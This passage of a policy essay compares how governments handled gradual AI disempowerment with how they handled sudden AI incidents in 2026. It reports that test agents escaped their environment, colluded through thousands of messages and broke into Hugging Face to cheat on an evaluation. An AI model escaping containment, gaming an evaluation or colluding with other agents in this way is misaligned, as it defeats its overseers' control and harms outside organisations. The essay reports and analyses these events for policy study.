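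*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. This is logically correct. Slowness is also no objection to a theory of gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require sudden progress, and slow change might make the loss of control easier to miss. Slow change does give people time to measure and adapt, though they may not use it.

The two views conflict more directly on what people will do at work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, which would keep institutions dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close supervision to lose out to firms that don't. In the bank example, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right as long as the checkers caught two costly errors a day, but Kulveit and colleagues would be right once the checkers caught only one. Regulators could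 change the result by making the bank pay more for each error. Which view is right could therefore vary by industry and country, and may depend partly on law.

### What governments have done so far

Binding rules in two European Union laws would slow this harm, although legislators wrote them mainly to protect people from wrong or unfair treatment by machines. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, to refuse decisions that a machine makes alone and that have serious consequences for them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but that duty had not yet taken effect in late 2026.

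Rules that require a human decision protect individuals better than they protect human influence over institutions. An official who approves 500 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has about 58 seconds for each. The law may count every approval as a human decision, even if the official rarely has time to find a reason to refuse. Neither these rules nor the EU's code of practice for advanced models limits how much of its total work a ministry may hand to AI. A ban on superintelligence, which some legislators have proposed, would not restrict delegation to less capable systems.

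International assessments cover parts of the problem. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and its advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). IISD explains that the report lists loss of control under malfunctions and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. In the report, loss of control means that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

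Gradual disempowerment does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It could happen without a malfunction, since every system could work as its owner intended. Individuals could remain free to make their own choices while having less and less effect on their government. The report summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, so it counts as inquiry on the scale of policy action.

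Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control assessment and "downstream impact assessment" as areas for research. Downstream impact assessment could include influence over institutions if researchers choose to study it. Setting research priorities is a modest response, but an appropriate one because nobody can yet measure this harm.

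### A warning that is too new to have failed

It is too early to call the January 2025 paper's warning about gradual disempowerment a failure. Less than two years passed between its publication and the end of 2026, and almost no successful warning has led to policy that fast. Even the relatively quick American ban on CFCs in spray cans took about four years. The general idea is older, but when the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow erosion of human potential in 2002, he didn't give governments a measurable harm to regulate.

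Kulveit and colleagues quote a more precise warning from the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that ended in its extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This gives officials dates, but no earlier signs that would show whether events are heading that way. If people still held power in 2035, Critch could say that he had always considered the other outcome just as likely.

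Warnings about gradual loss of control would be more useful if they included predictions of effects that should appear sooner. If institutions serve people largely because they depend on those people, then agencies that replace most of their staff with AI should become less responsive to complaints than similar agencies that don't. Towns where AI profits replace wages as the main source of tax revenue should start to spend less on schools. Researchers could test either prediction within a few years, although they would have to check that the agencies and towns weren't already changing for other reasons. If neither effect appeared even where institutions had delegated the most to AI, the case for the hypothesis would be much weaker.

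Until then, as with leaded petrol in 1926, it is easier to defend rejecting the most expensive remedies, such as keeping AI out of whole industries, than to defend collecting no evidence. Holding annual drills without AI and keeping a public record of which decisions an agency has delegated to it would cost little.

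## How governments answered the AI incidents of 2026

A gradual loss of human influence never forces officials to respond by a particular date. In the summer of 2026, the same officials faced sudden incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents allow a closer comparison of sudden and slow harms than ozone and climate do, because both kinds of AI harm involve the same technology, the same companies and mostly the same politicians.

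### The breaches

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when some of them escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. They did so to cheat on an evaluation, without human direction, according to Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). An independent review cited in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not know about the attack for about a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

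Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its own models had got into outside organisations during security tests, and Meta made a similar disclosure. El Cronista reports that there were also breaches of Australia's public healthcare system, which independent researchers discovered before the technology companies did.

These incidents were near misses. Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, both AI safety organisations, attributed the lack of a catastrophe to luck or to the agents' narrow goals. The incidents can therefore show how governments respond to an alarming event that does little damage, but not how they would respond to deaths.

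### What followed by early December

| Date in 2026 | Step | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | A House member asks for open hearings with AI chief executives | None; only a request |
| August and September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing | None; the companies acted |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley investigates the Hugging Face breach | Inquiry |
| September | Legislators in the United States and Britain propose bans on superintelligence | None so far; a binding rule if passed |
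| 25 September | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents | Voluntary measure |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary measure |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry into AI companies | Inquiry |
| 4 October | President Trump announces a task force that will report in 120 days | Inquiry |
| 19 November | House members form an AI safety caucus | Inquiry, at most |
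| 3 December | Officials and companies set dates for carrying out the accord | Voluntary measure |

None of these steps legally requires an AI company to make its systems safer. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, but they could resume it when they chose. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

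The proposed bans would bind companies if passed. Common Dreams describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and a similar one by Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as a system that could "disempower state authorities", so it doesn't cover gradual delegation to weaker systems.

The accord is the most substantial step. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of these measures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

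Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and how it is tested. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These dates at least allow outsiders to see whether the companies do what they agreed to do.

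On the day of the accord, Trump also signed two executive orders, which do bind federal agencies. One required them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the other concerned a government website.

### Did the incidents cause these steps?

Some of the steps began too early for the breach to have caused them. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed the breach. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced AI systems, to a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. The bill looks like a response because its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It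 would require companies to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent checks.

Legislators were worried before July, too. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April discussion where members of both parties shared their fears, partly because Anthropic had announced a model that seemed able to hack major institutions. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put guardrails in place, and that in ten years "the house is on fire".

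Binding laws on advanced AI also came before the incidents. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers to file information on catastrophic risks, and New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Greg Jensen, an investor quoted by Common Dreams, said that "until the AI starts killing people", history suggests that "we're not going to do anything". Three legislatures acted without any deaths, so his claim is wrong in general, though it is closer to the truth for the federal government in 2026.

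Federal officials were even trying to remove some of the existing binding rules. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous". The June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build models. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

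The incidents had a clearer effect on the wording of the measures. In the accord, the companies promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what the agents had done in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. This resembles the 1938 drug law, where the poisonings had a clearer effect on what the law contained than on whether it passed.

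Politicians also cited the incidents as their reason for acting. In August, Rep. Greg Casar (2026) asked for hearings because AI models had hacked other organisations. Ten House members wrote to their leaders about "warning shots" on 15 September, and Whitesides cited the July breach when he launched the caucus. These statements are direct evidence that the incidents prompted action, but people who already want a law also have reason to cite the latest scare. Obernolte and Trahan, for example, signed the September letter more than three months after they had published their draft.

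In the same weeks, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, on 12 September, and a former researcher at the company warned that developers were gambling with people's lives. An election was approaching. As late as 14 September, two months after the breach, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had said a day earlier that Congress was less qualified than the companies to write the rules.

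The accord came 15 days after Trump's post. The simplest explanation is that he hadn't changed his mind, since the accord left the companies to police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that in June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their release, and describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction. If that is right, the administration did more about AI safety with the June order, a month before the breach, than it promised in the accord, eleven weeks after the breach.

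The incidents probably caused Hawley's investigation, the letters and some of the accord's wording, and helped create the caucus. They did not start the FTC's inquiry or the federal bill. Mengesha notes that many researchers expect governments to accept strict and costly measures only after near misses. The 2026 incidents have not yet produced any such measure.

### What voters rejected in November

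On 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. AI was an issue in many races, mostly because of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. In an NBC exit poll cited in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. The economy, the price of petrol, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres mattered to over half of voters but were not their most crucial issue.

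The NBC result may not reflect opinion about runaway agents, because MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* describes the question as covering AI and data centres together. A survey of 1,000 adults in August, soon after the breach became public, is more informative. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the survey's researchers, reports that 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned environmental concerns such as water, 15 per cent noise and other effects on daily life, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry, less than half the share who mentioned the environment, and they may not all have been thinking of Hugging Face.

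Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres, including a ban on building them in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. These were some of the strictest AI-related rules adopted in the United States that year, and they addressed a steady nuisance to people living nearby rather than a sudden incident or a diffuse harm. Those people can see a data centre, know who owns it, and can stop it with a local vote. The strong response is roughly what Olson's theory would predict, and it suggests that a harm can prompt strict rules without being sudden if it is local and obvious.

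Ballot measures have an unusual advantage because they bypass the legislature, but Americans cannot vote directly on a federal law about AI agents or job losses.

The new Democratic majority will not be able to override a Trump veto on its own. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes, and Democrats are 11 senators and 31 representatives short. A binding federal rule therefore needs either Republican votes or the president's consent.

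### A dispute over who owns the problem

Some Democrats want a special panel to bring Congress's work on AI together. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee because Congress had made so little progress since Democrats formed an AI working group three years earlier. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was running for party leader, supported a joint committee. Senators who chair committees, or soon will, were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden wanted to see the details, Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea, and the Republican Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense".

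Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues, much as the FTC campaigned in the 1930s to keep the FDA from regulating advertising. Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen as leader on 1 December, and Schumer had not said where he stood. The House will decide on the panel in the rules it adopts in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

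Bills are harder to pass when many committees share responsibility for them. If the June draft had been filed as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. If each had an 80 per cent chance of approving its part, and they decided independently, the chance of all eight approving would have been about 17 per cent. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split the draft up. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of it had reached the House floor by mid-September.

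A select committee might not help much. The House created select committees on climate change in 2007 and 2019, and neither had the power to write bills. A committee chair who opposes a new panel may be protecting their own committee's jurisdiction, or may expect the panel to delay a bill that is nearly ready. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* reports that Zoe Lofgren, who is poised to lead the Science Committee, has made AI one of her three legislative priorities. If she and the other chairs move their bills quickly in 2027, concern about delay will seem a more plausible reason for opposing a new panel.

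Some disagreements would remain under any committee structure. A panel of House Democrats rejected the June draft on the day it appeared because it did not "meet the enormity of the moment", in the words of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026). Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like the FDA's, whose officials could work on the problem full time.

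The chairs are competing for a subject that voters care about, but none is known to be competing to take on gradual disempowerment. The new caucus won't easily fill that gap. It has three co-chairs and 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. But a caucus is an informal group and cannot pass a bill through committee. The dangers named at its launch were catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems and threats to national security. It plans to assemble experts and officials after significant incidents, so a gradual loss of human influence without an incident would not prompt a meeting.

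### Sudden and slow harms under the same government

The federal government answered the incidents with a voluntary measure within eleven weeks. Its response to job losses is still at the level of inquiry or monitoring, well over a year after Amodei's warning. The response to the incidents was faster but only one grade stronger, and the 1927 limit on leaded petrol shows how little a voluntary measure can do.

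Even this small difference may have little to do with speed. The remedy for escaping agents is cheap, since AI companies already test their own models and an outside auditor costs them little. Supporting people who lose their jobs could cost billions. Companies also have their own reasons to want better controls on agents, because they risk lawsuits and lost customers if their agents hack a business partner, but they keep the savings when they replace workers.

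Industry opposition may explain why the response to the incidents went no further. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that Leading the Future, the industry's campaign fund, had $100 million and spent more than $8 million of it opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. That could easily discourage other legislators from regulating AI, although the spending doesn't show that it did.

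The evidence for the incidents was also better than the evidence for slower harms. Investigators could read the agents' messages, while economists still disagree about whether AI is causing the weak employment of young workers. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups must contribute money to stay below a dangerous threshold. When players don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. Nobody knows the threshold for a gradual loss of control. The July breach proved that agents could escape, though it didn't reveal a threshold for a sudden loss of control.

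A scandal over computer chips suggests that the federal response was also weak because the government's AI institute lacked legal power. On 29 October, the *New York Times* reported that American officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, a data centre company suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. Within 25 days, the Commerce Department had closed a loophole in its export rules and put Megaspeed on a list of restricted companies. Both steps were binding, and the department could take them because it already had power over exports, whereas neither of the AI institutes in Washington and London can stop a company from running a dangerous test. The scandal also seems to have made a difference. The department's agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department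 in late 2025, but the company joined the list only after the story broke.

The scandal also took attention away from the breach. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks promised investigations. Of its ten latest entries, eight concerned Nvidia and none concerned Hugging Face. Downs expected people to lose interest in a problem once they saw how much they would have to give up to solve it, but here the scandal drew their attention away first.

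The slow harms are also an imperfect comparison group, because the incidents may have affected the response to them. Democrats introduced their three main employment bills between August and October, after the breach. The incidents may have made Democrats more willing to act on AI in general, or Democrats may simply have been preparing for the election. Extending Chueri and Törnberg's count of parliamentary speeches, which stops in April 2026, would help show how the incidents affected attention to the slower harm. If speeches about AI and work became more common after July in countries without an election, the incidents probably drew attention to that harm. If they became rarer, the incidents probably drew attention away from it.

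Less than five months passed between the breach and early December. Even the Chernobyl treaties took five months, and governments took 13 years after the first ozone warning to agree on binding international limits.
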